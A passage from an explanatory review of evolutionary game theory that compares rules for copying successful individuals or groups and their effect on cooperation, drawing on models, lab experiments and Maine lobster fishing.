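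The two models also use different measures of success. Murase and colleagues compare the two strategies' chances of taking over, while the 2025 paper starts with all three strategies present and asks whether they continue to coexist. A population could do well by one measure and badly by the other. The results would conflict only if both models had people play inside their own groups, with the option to stay out of the game, and still gave different results for the effect of copying outsiders.

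## Copying successful groups rather than successful individuals

In the earlier example of two groups of ten, an observer who copied the highest earner in the richer group would always copy a defector, while one who picked the richer group and copied a random member would copy a cooperator eight times out of ten. *When groups attract*, the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, compares these two ways of copying in populations where one person can belong to several groups at once, such as a family, a workplace and a sports club.

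### Three rules for choosing a role model

The population is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two people, and each link represents a group. Each person plays the public goods game in every group they belong to, and either contributes one unit in every group or contributes nothing. A person's payoff is their total from all their games. A group's payoff is the average of its members' totals, including what they earned in other groups.

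At each update, one person picks one of their own groups, then picks a member of it (possibly themselves), and copies that member. Wang and colleagues compare three rules:

- Under individual-biased copying, people pick a group at random and then favour members who earn more.
- Under group-biased copying, people favour groups that earn more and then pick a member at random.
- Under group-and-individual-biased copying, people favour high earners at both steps.

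This rule favours high earners by drawing role models in proportion to their fitness, exp(δ × payoff), where δ plays the same role as β in the Fermi rule. Under the Fermi rule, the role model is random and payoffs affect whether the observer copies, whereas here payoffs affect who becomes the role model and the observer always copies. The two rules are closely related, because a person choosing between two groups in this way picks the richer one with exactly the Fermi probability.

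Suppose a defector belongs to two groups of four, with r = 3. The other three members of the first group all cooperate, the other three members of the second all defect, and none of these six has another group. The first group then earns 1.5 on average and the second 0.56. With δ = 1, the defector's chances are:

| Rule | Picks the first group | Then picks a cooperator | Becomes a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
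| Random at both steps | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Individual-biased | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Group-biased | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Biased at both steps | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Favouring rich groups helps cooperation and favouring rich individuals hurts it. In this example the two effects almost exactly cancel when people do both.

### How productive the public good must be

Wang and colleagues also let people switch behaviour at random now and then, and worked out when cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run under weak selection. They express the condition through r/g, the share of each unit that a contributor gets back, so contributing is a sacrifice when r/g is below 1. In a large population where everyone belongs to k groups of g people, and two people share at most one group, cooperators are in the majority when r/g exceeds

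group-biased: k/(k + g − 1)

individual-biased: 1

biased at both steps: (kg + k)/(kg + k + g − 1)

| Groups per person, k | Group size, g | Group-biased | Individual-biased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.86 |

Under group-biased copying, these thresholds mark where cooperation begins to do well because one person's contributions raise the total earnings of the members of a group they belong to. With k = 2 and g = 4, a cooperator pays 2 units, one in each group. The contribution to the first group returns r in total to its members, including the cooperator, who also receives r/4 from the second group. The sum, 1.25r, exceeds the cost of 2 if r is above 1.6, or r/g above 0.40.

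Under individual-biased copying, contributing has to raise the cooperator's own earnings, which requires r to be above 4. When people favour high earners at both steps, the condition adds the cooperator's own gain or loss to the average gain in the group, so the threshold lies between the other two, closer to the one for individual-biased copying.

Belonging to more groups makes cooperation harder under the group-biased rule, because a cooperator then contributes to more pools and most of the return from those pools goes to people outside any one group.

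### Real networks

Wang and colleagues calculated the same thresholds for 24 real populations of 31 to 510 people. A group was, for example, the co-authors of a paper, the recipients of an email or pupils standing close together. Group-biased copying had the lowest threshold in all 24 populations.

The gap between the copying rules was large in the five political networks, where members of the US Congress form a group if they sponsor the same bill or sit on the same committee. The mean threshold for r divided by the average group size was 0.103 under group-biased copying, 0.846 when people favoured high earners at both steps, and 1.207 under individual-biased copying. If the average group had 15 members, contributions would have to multiply by about 1.5, 12.7 and 18 respectively for selection to favour cooperation.

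The memberships are the only real data in these calculations. Nobody observed legislators playing a public goods game or choosing role models, so the figures show how well a given pattern of memberships would support cooperation if people behaved as the model assumes.

In very small populations, the rule that favours high earners at both steps loses most of its advantage. It brought the threshold below 1 in only 0.14 per cent of 12,082 structures of six to eight people, while group-biased copying did so in 99.69 per cent.

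### Which rule spreads with cooperation

In the model, an observer copies the role model's copying rule along with the behaviour, so the rules compete with each other. A person's rule has no direct effect on their payoff, but it affects how long they keep cooperating. Cooperators who favour successful groups tend to copy other cooperators and so keep cooperating, while those who favour successful individuals more often switch to defection. Among defectors, those who favour successful groups are the most likely to start cooperating. Group-biased copying therefore becomes more common among cooperators and less common among defectors.

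Wang and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, and it held in all 24 real populations, but the effect can be modest. In a co-authorship network of historians, cooperators who used the group-biased rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, and cooperators who used the other two rules made up 12.8 and 12.7 per cent. Thus 37 per cent of cooperators used the group-biased rule, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Cooperators were still a minority, at about 41 per cent, with r equal to the average group size.

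Across 16,469 random structures of 100 people, structures with more cooperation also had more group-biased copying (a rank correlation of 0.75). These calculations set r to 1.17 times the average group size, so in a typical group, contributors got back more from their own contribution than they gave. The correlation therefore provides little evidence about cooperation that requires a sacrifice. The thresholds are more direct evidence for that case.

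Wang and colleagues also asked six language models which rule they would use. On average, the models preferred a rule that favours high earners at both steps. They contributed least often when the prompt gave them an individual-oriented identity.

### One group, and groups of the right size

None of this works if the whole population is a single group. Group-biased copying then means copying a random person, since there is no other group to choose. The other two rules become identical, and both favour defectors. With all three rules in play, the cooperators' long-run share in a group of N people is

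1/2 − δ(1 − v)(N − 1) / [6(Nv − v + 1)]

where v is the probability that an update is a random change. With δ = 0.025 and v = 0.05, this is 47.5 per cent for ten people and 43.4 per cent for 100. The multiplier r has no effect, as in the single populations that Foster, Knight and Krapohl studied.

Linking several such groups can raise cooperation above one half. Wang and colleagues linked them either through one person who belonged to every group or through a central group that contained one member of each. When r equalled the group size and there were many groups, cooperation was highest with groups of about seven in the first design and about five in the second.

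In the random structures, too, groups of intermediate size did best, as cooperation rose slightly with average group size and then fell. Wang and colleagues derive a best size only for populations where people belong to fewer than two groups on average. This restriction seems to come from a slip in their formula for finite populations, which disagrees with their threshold for large ones. With the formula corrected, a best size exists for any average number of groups per person, k, and is roughly √(N/k) in a population of N. For 1,000 people with two groups each, that is about 22. The threshold for r/g is 0.71 at that size and only 0.72 in groups of 50, but it rises to 0.86 in pairs.

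### The earlier comparison of five rules

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, had already studied copying in overlapping groups, with each population using a single fixed rule. They asked when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. Their formulas give these thresholds for large populations with k = 2 and g = 4, where overlapping groups share one member:

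| Choice of group | Choice of person | Threshold for r/g |
|---|---|---|
| By fitness | Random | 0.40 |
| By fitness | By fitness, leaving out the observer | 0.67 |
| By fitness | By fitness, including the observer | 0.77 |
| Random | By fitness | 1 |
| Random | Random, then the observer compares payoffs | 1 |

The three rules that appear in both papers have the same thresholds in each, although one paper measures a lone cooperator's success and the other a long-run average.

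The bottom row is closest to the Fermi rule, because the observer meets a random group member and then decides by comparing payoffs. Wang and colleagues show that in any finite population its threshold is slightly above 1, so cooperation succeeds only where contributing already raises the contributor's own payoff. Overlapping groups alone therefore do not promote cooperation among people who use a pairwise comparison rule; the advantage comes instead from comparing groups.

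Under group-biased copying, cooperation evolves more easily when groups share more members. If neighbouring groups of four share two members instead of one, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.33. A cooperator's contribution to the second group then also benefits a second member of the first group, so the first group gets back more of what the cooperator contributes.

### Playing with some people and copying others

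In both of these models, people copy only those they play with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, separated the two. Each person has links to some people as partners in the donation game and to some as possible role models:

- h is the number of partners.
- g is the number of possible role models (no longer the size of a group).
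- l is the number of people who are both.

From time to time a random person gives up their strategy and takes over that of one of their g role models, whom they draw in proportion to fitness. Biologists call this death-birth updating, since it also describes neighbours competing to fill the place of an individual that died. In a large population under weak selection, a lone cooperator has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if

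b/c > hg/l

| Partners, h | Role models, g | Both, l | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | impossible |

Cooperation evolves most easily when each individual's partners are also its role models. The condition is then the known rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, must exceed the number of neighbours. Adding role models who are not partners, or partners who are not role models, raises the threshold. If no one's partners are also their role models, the population behaves as if everyone mixed with everyone, and cooperation fails however large the benefit.

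Cooperators do well only if they tend to meet each other. Copying makes people alike, so people are more like their role models than like strangers. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that two people with a copying link got their strategy from a common source with probability 1/(g − 1), and are otherwise no more alike than strangers. Partners without a copying link are no more alike than strangers, so help between them benefits cooperators and defectors equally.

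The formula can also be derived by adding up gains and losses, as with the thresholds for groups. A cooperator loses hc in total. Each of its g role models is also a partner with probability l/g, so a role model gains bl/g from the cooperator on average. Cooperation spreads if bl/g > hc.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the condition with 15 million simulated runs for each combination of settings. The simulations matched it closely, apart from a correction that shrinks as the population grows. With h = 8, g = 6 and l = 4, b/c must exceed 12 according to the formula, and the threshold in the simulations was about 15 for 100 people and 12.5 for 500.

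The result depends on how people copy and on the game. The companion paper *Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) shows that the condition becomes b/c > h(g + 2)/l if people may also keep their own strategy in proportion to its fitness. If instead a successful person is chosen first and then replaces a random neighbour, cooperation is never favoured, because the cooperator competes directly with the people it has helped. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating can be the best reply, a lone cooperator can do better than chance even with no overlap.

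*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* later found a partial exception in simulations of public goods games. People played only with their immediate neighbours but could copy others from a wider circle. As that circle widened, cooperation fell at first, as the formula suggests, but then recovered somewhat or stopped falling. When people also played with more distant neighbours, cooperation disappeared.

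### Why looking outside the group can still help

Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition seems to contradict the finding that cooperation can spread between separate groups when people observe outsiders. Outsiders are role models but not partners, so they raise g, the number of role models, without changing l, the number of role models who are also partners. If people in groups of ten play with their nine group mates, and copy nine outsiders as often as they copy those group mates, then under the formula the required b/c doubles from 9 to 18.

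The difference comes from how often people copy outsiders. In Murase and colleagues' model of separate groups, nearly all copying is among people who play together, which keeps group members alike. Frequent copying of outsiders would make them less alike, as it did in the two groups of ten.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, provide a case that combines both requirements. They derived the threshold for b/c on any network under death-birth updating and weak selection, with links of different strengths. One example is a population on n islands of equal size, with strong links inside each island and very weak links between them, and with people playing and copying along the same links. Cooperation then needs

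b/c > (N − 2)(N − n) / (Nn − 2N + 2n)

where N is the total population. For 100 people the thresholds are:

| Islands | People per island | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

Among equally sized islands, the threshold is lowest when the links between them are weakest. Stronger links mix the islands and make cooperation harder.

Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, cooperation in separate groups requires β_out to be larger than β_in. Death-birth updating produces this difference automatically. When people draw a role model in proportion to fitness, they are more likely to choose an outsider if the outsider earns a lot and also if their own group mates earn little. The difference in earnings between two groups therefore counts twice, as if β_out were about twice β_in. With that ratio, and with people unable to draw themselves,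 Murase and colleagues' condition gives a threshold for b/c of one less than the group size when there are many groups. Allen and colleagues' formula approaches the same value.

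## How people copy, and whom

The earlier models' results depend on numbers that the modellers chose: how strongly payoffs sway an observer, how often people change strategy at random, and how often they look outside their own group. Experiments have measured some of these, and random changes were far more common than in most models.

### Four hundred students on a grid

Traulsen and colleagues designed their 2010 experiment to measure the copying rule. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a player chose either to cooperate or to defect with all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector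 earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. In units of 10 cents, this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one unit added to every payoff.

After each round, players saw what their four neighbours had chosen and earned. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, and the computer reshuffled them every round in the other ten.

With fixed neighbours, 62 per cent of early choices matched "imitate the best", the rule Vega-Redondo's firms followed, applied here to neighbours. The share that did not match, 38 per cent at first, shrank by about 4 per cent per round, which would leave it at about 15 per cent by the end. A player who tosses a coin matches the rule half the time by chance, so the share of random choices must be about twice the share of mismatches. In Traulsen and colleagues' fitted model, players therefore choose at random 76 per cent of the time at first and about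 half the time on average over the game.

A more direct measure comes from the 1,445 cases in which all four neighbours had done the same as the player, leaving nobody different to copy. Cooperators still switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. If a random choice picks either action equally often, these rates also imply that about half of the choices were random. Some of these apparently random choices may have been deliberate. Traulsen and colleagues point out that a player surrounded by cooperators may defect to get the highest payoff before a neighbour does.

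In the other 4,315 cases, at least one neighbour had chosen differently. Traulsen and colleagues could not tell which neighbour a player compared themselves with, so they used the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. Players were more likely to switch the further ahead this neighbour was, and the fitted Fermi curve has β = 1.20 ± 0.25 with payoffs in euros. Using the average lead of the neighbours who had made the opposite choice gives β = 1.15. On the fitted curve, a player switches with probability 0.62 if the neighbour earned 40 cents more and 0.72 if the neighbour earned 80 cents more.

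These payoffs are totals over four neighbours. Using the average payoff per partner, in units of the cost c as in the earlier examples, gives β ≈ 0.5, which matches the benchmark derived earlier from Schlag's rule. That is too strong for the weak-selection formulas, even in a group of ten.

However, a single curve does not fit cooperators and defectors equally well. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted them separately, a cooperator whose best defecting neighbour earned the same switched with probability 0.53, while a defector whose best cooperating neighbour earned the same switched with probability 0.31. The Fermi rule gives a probability of one half in both cases.

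### Agreeing with the best neighbour by accident

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the same 400 players again and included the groups with reshuffled neighbours. In about 75 per cent of choices, the player did what the best-earning neighbour had done in the previous round. This is weak evidence for imitation, because the best earner in a neighbourhood was nearly always a defector. Players who defected for any reason therefore usually appeared to be copying that neighbour, and the share of apparent imitators was almost identical to the share of defectors.

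To see how much of the agreement was accidental, Grujić and colleagues kept every player's choices but assigned the players random neighbours, 10,000 times. Players could not have imitated these neighbours, yet agreement was almost as high as in the real data. The small difference was statistically significant, so there was some imitation, but much less than one would infer from the 75 per cent figure.

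They then fitted three rules to the choices and simulated populations that followed those rules. One rule, "moody conditional cooperation", uses a player's own last choice and the number of neighbours who cooperated, but not payoffs. The more neighbours had cooperated, the more likely players were to cooperate again if they had just cooperated, and the less likely they were to cooperate if they had just defected.

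| Rule | Fit to the players' choices | Do fixed neighbours help cooperation in simulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour, with no random choices | Disagrees with 38% of early choices | Yes |
| Copy the best neighbour or choose at random | Random share starts at 76% and falls by about 4% per round | No |
| Fermi rule with random changes | β = 1.20 per euro, with 25–28% spontaneous switching | No |
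| Moody conditional cooperation | Response to cooperating neighbours rises after cooperating and falls after defecting | No |

The table shows Traulsen and colleagues' estimates for fixed neighbours. Grujić and colleagues found no significant difference in any rule when neighbours changed every round.

The Fermi rule and moody conditional cooperation are hard to tell apart in this game. A player earns more when more neighbours cooperate. Under the Fermi rule, having many cooperating neighbours therefore makes both cooperators and defectors less likely to switch, because cooperators are less far behind the defectors and defectors are further ahead of the cooperators. Moody conditional cooperation produces the same pattern. Players may have been comparing payoffs, reciprocating, or sticking with an action that had paid well. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary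 what neighbours earn separately from what they do.

The results of Grujić and colleagues correct an earlier conclusion by Traulsen and colleagues, that people also copy what is common. Traulsen and colleagues had found cooperation most likely when all four neighbours cooperated. When Grujić and colleagues separated players by whether they had last cooperated or defected, the two groups responded to the number of cooperating neighbours in opposite directions, and the overall effect of that number disappeared.

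Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined at the same pace with fixed and reshuffled neighbours. On Szabó and Tőke's grid, cooperators survived by forming clusters, but a cluster cannot last if its members keep defecting at random. Helbing and Yu's commentary *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) describes the finding as holding over the time spans an experiment can cover, which leaves open whether clusters would form later. Grujić and colleagues' simulations of much larger grids suggest they would not form as long as people keep experimenting.

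### Seeing what others earn

If people in a social dilemma copy the best earner, contributions should fall once they can see what others earn. In *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, Molleman and Gächter (2018) had 540 participants, mostly students, play in groups of five in China and Britain. Players chose between two crops on a virtual farm, and in one part of the experiment the payoffs formed a public goods game with r = 3, plus some random noise. Before each decision, players could pay two points to see up to four pieces of information about the others, each being one person's last choice or last payoff.

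Chinese participants looked in 55 per cent of periods and British participants in 39 per cent. Among those who looked at least once, payoffs made up 56 per cent of Chinese participants' requests and 44 per cent of British participants' requests. This surprised Molleman and Gächter, who had expected people from a more collectivist society to attend more to the majority. Participants in both countries responded similarly to what they saw, switching crops more often when people who had chosen the other crop earned more.

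Participants who more often asked for payoffs cooperated less. They may have learned from the payoffs that defection earns more, or people who were already selfish may have been more curious about earnings. Molleman and Gächter cite earlier experiments in which groups of payoff-based learners cooperated less than groups of majority-based learners. They found no such difference between their own groups, probably because each group lasted only five periods.

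Participants in both countries also asked to see payoffs far more often in games where a crop's payoff did not depend on what others planted. In the models, people compare payoffs at the same fixed rate in every game.

Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, compared three kinds of copying in one online experiment: following the top earner, the group average, or a prestigious player (the winner of a quiz). The 286 participants played six rounds in groups of four. Each contributed between 0 and 10 units to a pot, which the computer doubled and divided equally. In a snowdrift version, everyone earned nothing for the round if the pot held fewer than 10 units. Only some participants saw information about their group.

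With that information, the average contribution fell from 6.05 to 4.89 units in the ordinary game and from 6.44 to 5.79 in the snowdrift version, according to the fitted model. The evidence for this drop is modest, since the 95 per cent interval for the effect only just excludes zero. People may also have contributed less without copying anyone. Watson and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned how little others were contributing and lowered their expectations.

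Following the top earner fitted the choices only slightly better than the other two kinds of copying. Watson and colleagues compared statistical models by how well each should predict new data. The best model, which included payoffs and prestige, beat a model with no copying by about half the standard error of the difference. Models with conformity did worst. Only 28 per cent of the participants who answered the question said they had used the information about others.

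Watson and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 people who behaved as their participants had. Contributions settled at about 5.7 units and stayed there for 100 rounds. This level depended a good deal on how inclined people were to contribute in the first place, and hardly at all on copying. Contributions collapsed only when the inclination itself spread in proportion to earnings, as strategies do in the evolutionary models. So cooperation may last a long time when people copy one another's contributions a little, but not when they copy the underlying inclination.

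### Single choices and whole populations

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites such results against imitation models. It states that imitation leaves up to 38 per cent of strategic changes unexplained, and that later experiments found people basing decisions on what others do rather than on what they earn. The 38 per cent comes from Traulsen and colleagues, so it is not additional evidence. It is the share of all choices in the earliest rounds, including choices to keep a strategy, and about a quarter is a better figure for the whole game. However, random choices that happened to agree with the best neighbour were counted as imitation, so the share of choices that owed nothing to imitation was larger.

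One can reply that these models are meant to describe populations, not predict single decisions. If individual choices vary for many unrelated reasons, the variation averages out, and a small effect of payoffs can still set the direction of change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the models this way. It applies the Fermi rule with mutation to a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe actions, and compares the predicted frequency of unsafe actions with the average in each treatment. Traulsen and colleagues' fitted model produced an average level of cooperation that did not differ significantly from the level in their experimental groups.

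This defence is fair, but matching an average is an easy test. In that fitted model, the level of cooperation comes almost entirely from the random choices. Imitation only pushes players towards defection, because the best neighbour is nearly always a defector. A rule that does not use payoffs can also produce much the same average. A population-level match can therefore support predictions for similar games, but it does not show that people compare payoffs.

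The difference matters when researchers apply a model to a new setting. If people are really reciprocating, showing them a richer group of cooperators elsewhere will not spread cooperation the way the out-group models predict. The review treats reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked well for them, as a complement to imitation, not a replacement. It also acknowledges that few experiments have tested reinforcement learning directly, and that other learning rules may reproduce the same behaviour.

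### Copying people of the same colour

None of these experiments gave players a second group to look at, but Montrey and Shultz's *Copy the In-group* (2021), an online study of 540 adults, did. Earlier studies had found that people prefer to copy members of their own group, but group members usually also know and resemble each other. Montrey and Shultz therefore used the minimal-group method, assigning people at random to groups whose members shared only a label, in this case a colour.

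*Even completely arbitrary group membership has a surprisingly strong influence* (Sanchez, 2022) describes a task in which participants guessed which of two nests a simulated rabbit was hiding in. They could use a machine that picked the right nest two thirds of the time. They also chose three earlier participants, whose group colours they knew, and saw which nest each had picked. Copying members of either group was equally useful, and the groups did not compete.

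| Participants observed | Share of agreements with own colour |
|---|---|
| Three (first experiment) | 62% |
| One | 71% |
| Two | 65% |
| Three | 60% |
| Four | 56% |

The lower four rows come from a second experiment, in which Montrey and Shultz varied how many people participants could observe. The bias shrank steadily as this number rose. They had suspected instead that observing an odd number might create the bias by forcing people to favour one colour.

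In the first experiment, participants also chose to observe their own colour 61 per cent of the time. If the agreements are a simple count, this is nearly enough to produce the 62 per cent, since people who mostly look at their own group will mostly agree with it. Montrey and Shultz describe this preference as strengthening a bias in copying, not as its only source.

Most participants did not rate their own colour as more reliable, before or after the game. In the second experiment, even those who rated their own group as less competent preferred to copy it. People may not have reported their true opinions, but this preference is hard to explain as a considered judgement about who guesses best.

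The two colour groups also came to behave differently, although their members were mixed together and could all observe one another. This can happen because, when people of one colour happen to prefer one nest, newcomers of that colour see that preference more easily and then reinforce it. In the models, out-group comparison is informative because groups differ in this way.

Montrey and Shultz (2022), in *Ingroup-Biased Copying Promotes Cultural Diversity and Complexity*, simulated the longer-term effects of a bias toward copying one's own group. The 400 simulated people, divided into 20 groups, could copy anybody, but with a certain probability each sought out a member of their own group instead of a random person. The bias slowed the mixing of the groups' traditions. Groups then had more varied traits to combine into new ones, and the population developed a more complex culture. When copying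 often failed, a strong bias did harm because traits died out with their owners before enough people had learned them.

The main simulations set this probability at 0.8 or 0.9. With two equally large colours, observing one's own colour 61 per cent of the time corresponds to a probability of 0.22, and agreeing with one's own colour 71 per cent of the time corresponds to 0.42. The laboratory results therefore show a bias, but a much weaker one than that behind the most striking simulated results.

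Young children may be less inclined to favor their own group when they copy. Gruber, Deschenaux and colleagues, in *Group Membership Influences More Social Identification Than Social Learning or Overimitation*, assigned 94 children aged three to five to teams. Team membership had a stronger effect on whom the children trusted and considered similar to themselves than on whom they learned from or on overimitation, which is copying steps that serve no purpose.

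### Trap limits in Maine

Waring and Acheson's *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* follows practices that spread, or failed to spread, between groups of fishermen over a century. Maine lobster fishermen belong to harbour gangs of about eight to 50 boats. Each gang defends its own stretch of water, sometimes by cutting the lines of intruders' traps. Gang members rarely move to another harbour and often think badly of their neighbours.

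From the 1950s, fishermen in most lobster gangs set more and more traps. Each gained by adding traps, but when all of them did, everyone had more work and fewer lobsters per trap. Proposals for a statewide limit failed in 17 legislatures in a row because the regions wanted different limits. In the 1970s, four island gangs limited their own traps. One of them, Swan's Island, got a legally protected zone with a limit of 475 traps in 1984, and its fishermen's incomes rose as their costs fell. Monhegan Island got a similar zone in 1998. Fishermen from Isle au Haut saw the benefits and asked the legislature for their own zone, but did not get one.

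In 1995, the state divided the coast into seven zones whose elected councils could propose rules for licence holders to vote on. All seven adopted trap limits within three years. Four zones then limited the entry of new fishermen, and two more did so later.

This sequence is consistent with groups copying successful neighbours, but it could have other explanations. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs had learned territorial tactics from each other, and they acknowledge that similar customs may have arisen independently. They infer imitation largely by elimination, since gangs seldom die out, split or exchange members. Zones with the same problem and the same new legal power might also have reached the same solution separately. The request from Isle au Haut is the clearest case of copying, because the fishermen there had seen particular neighbours benefit.

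What happened on Isle au Haut also differs from the copying in the models. No fisherman there adopted a neighbour's restraint while everyone around him kept adding traps. The gang sought a rule that would bind all its members at once, so that no one would have to cooperate alone. Practices that benefited the individual did spread by copying. Some fishermen discovered that an escape hole for undersized lobsters saved them the work of throwing these back, and tried to keep it secret, but others found out and adopted it. It was later easy to pass a law requiring the holes. A maximum legal size for lobsters, which cost individuals money, took from 1905 to 1933 to become law, and passed only after catches and prices had collapsed.

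### Setting the parameters

The measurements matter most for assumptions about random change. The two-level model of cooperation assumes that mutations are extremely rare. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses a rate typical of simulations on a grid, one random change in every 100,000 updates. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, about half of all choices were random. By a rough calculation, if half of all updates are random and β is 0.5, a group of ten hovers around four cooperators, however many it started with. A cooperator in one group out-earns a defector in another only if the cooperator's group has over four more cooperators than the defector's, and two such groups will seldom differ by that much.

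Random choices became rarer as the players gained experience. If the decline had continued at the same pace, fewer than 1 per cent of choices would have gone against "imitate the best" after about 95 rounds. That figure is extrapolated from 25 rounds, and Grujić and colleagues note that random changes remained substantial during those rounds. Results that hold over a wide range of settings are more reliable than this extrapolation. When Nowak varied the parameters for repeated games, payoffs stayed high over a broad range of β and of intermediate mutation rates, and some games lost efficiency only at β = 1,000.

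An intensity of selection near 0.5, in units of the cost, is a reasonable starting point for this game. Murase and colleagues set both intensities to 10 in their simulations of repeated games, which makes observers about twenty times as sensitive to payoff differences. Defectors' reluctance to change also matters. If a defector in a group of defectors saw a member of a fully cooperative group earning 80 cents more, the curve fitted to defectors gives a 0.5 probability of copying that person, compared with 0.72 under the common curve. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because defectors in the experiment mostly saw cooperators who earned less than they did.

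Montrey and Shultz's participants directed 39 per cent of their observations at the other colour. Boyd and Richerson's norms need only a few per cent to cross a boundary, and 39 per cent is far too many for groups of ten to settle on one strategy between out-group comparisons. But everyone in Montrey and Shultz's experiment was equally easy to observe, so the figure measures only preference. The rate μ_out in a model also depends on opportunity, and a Maine fisherman with few friendly contacts in the next harbour has little.

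No experiment described here measured β_in and β_out in the same social dilemma, so it is unknown whether β_out is ever as far above β_in as the two-level model requires. Only the Bonn market experiment varied whose earnings players saw, and its results suggested the opposite. Montrey and Shultz's participants saw what others chose but not how well they did. Montrey told Sanchez that a key unanswered question is whether people would still prefer to copy their own group when doing so leaves them worse off.
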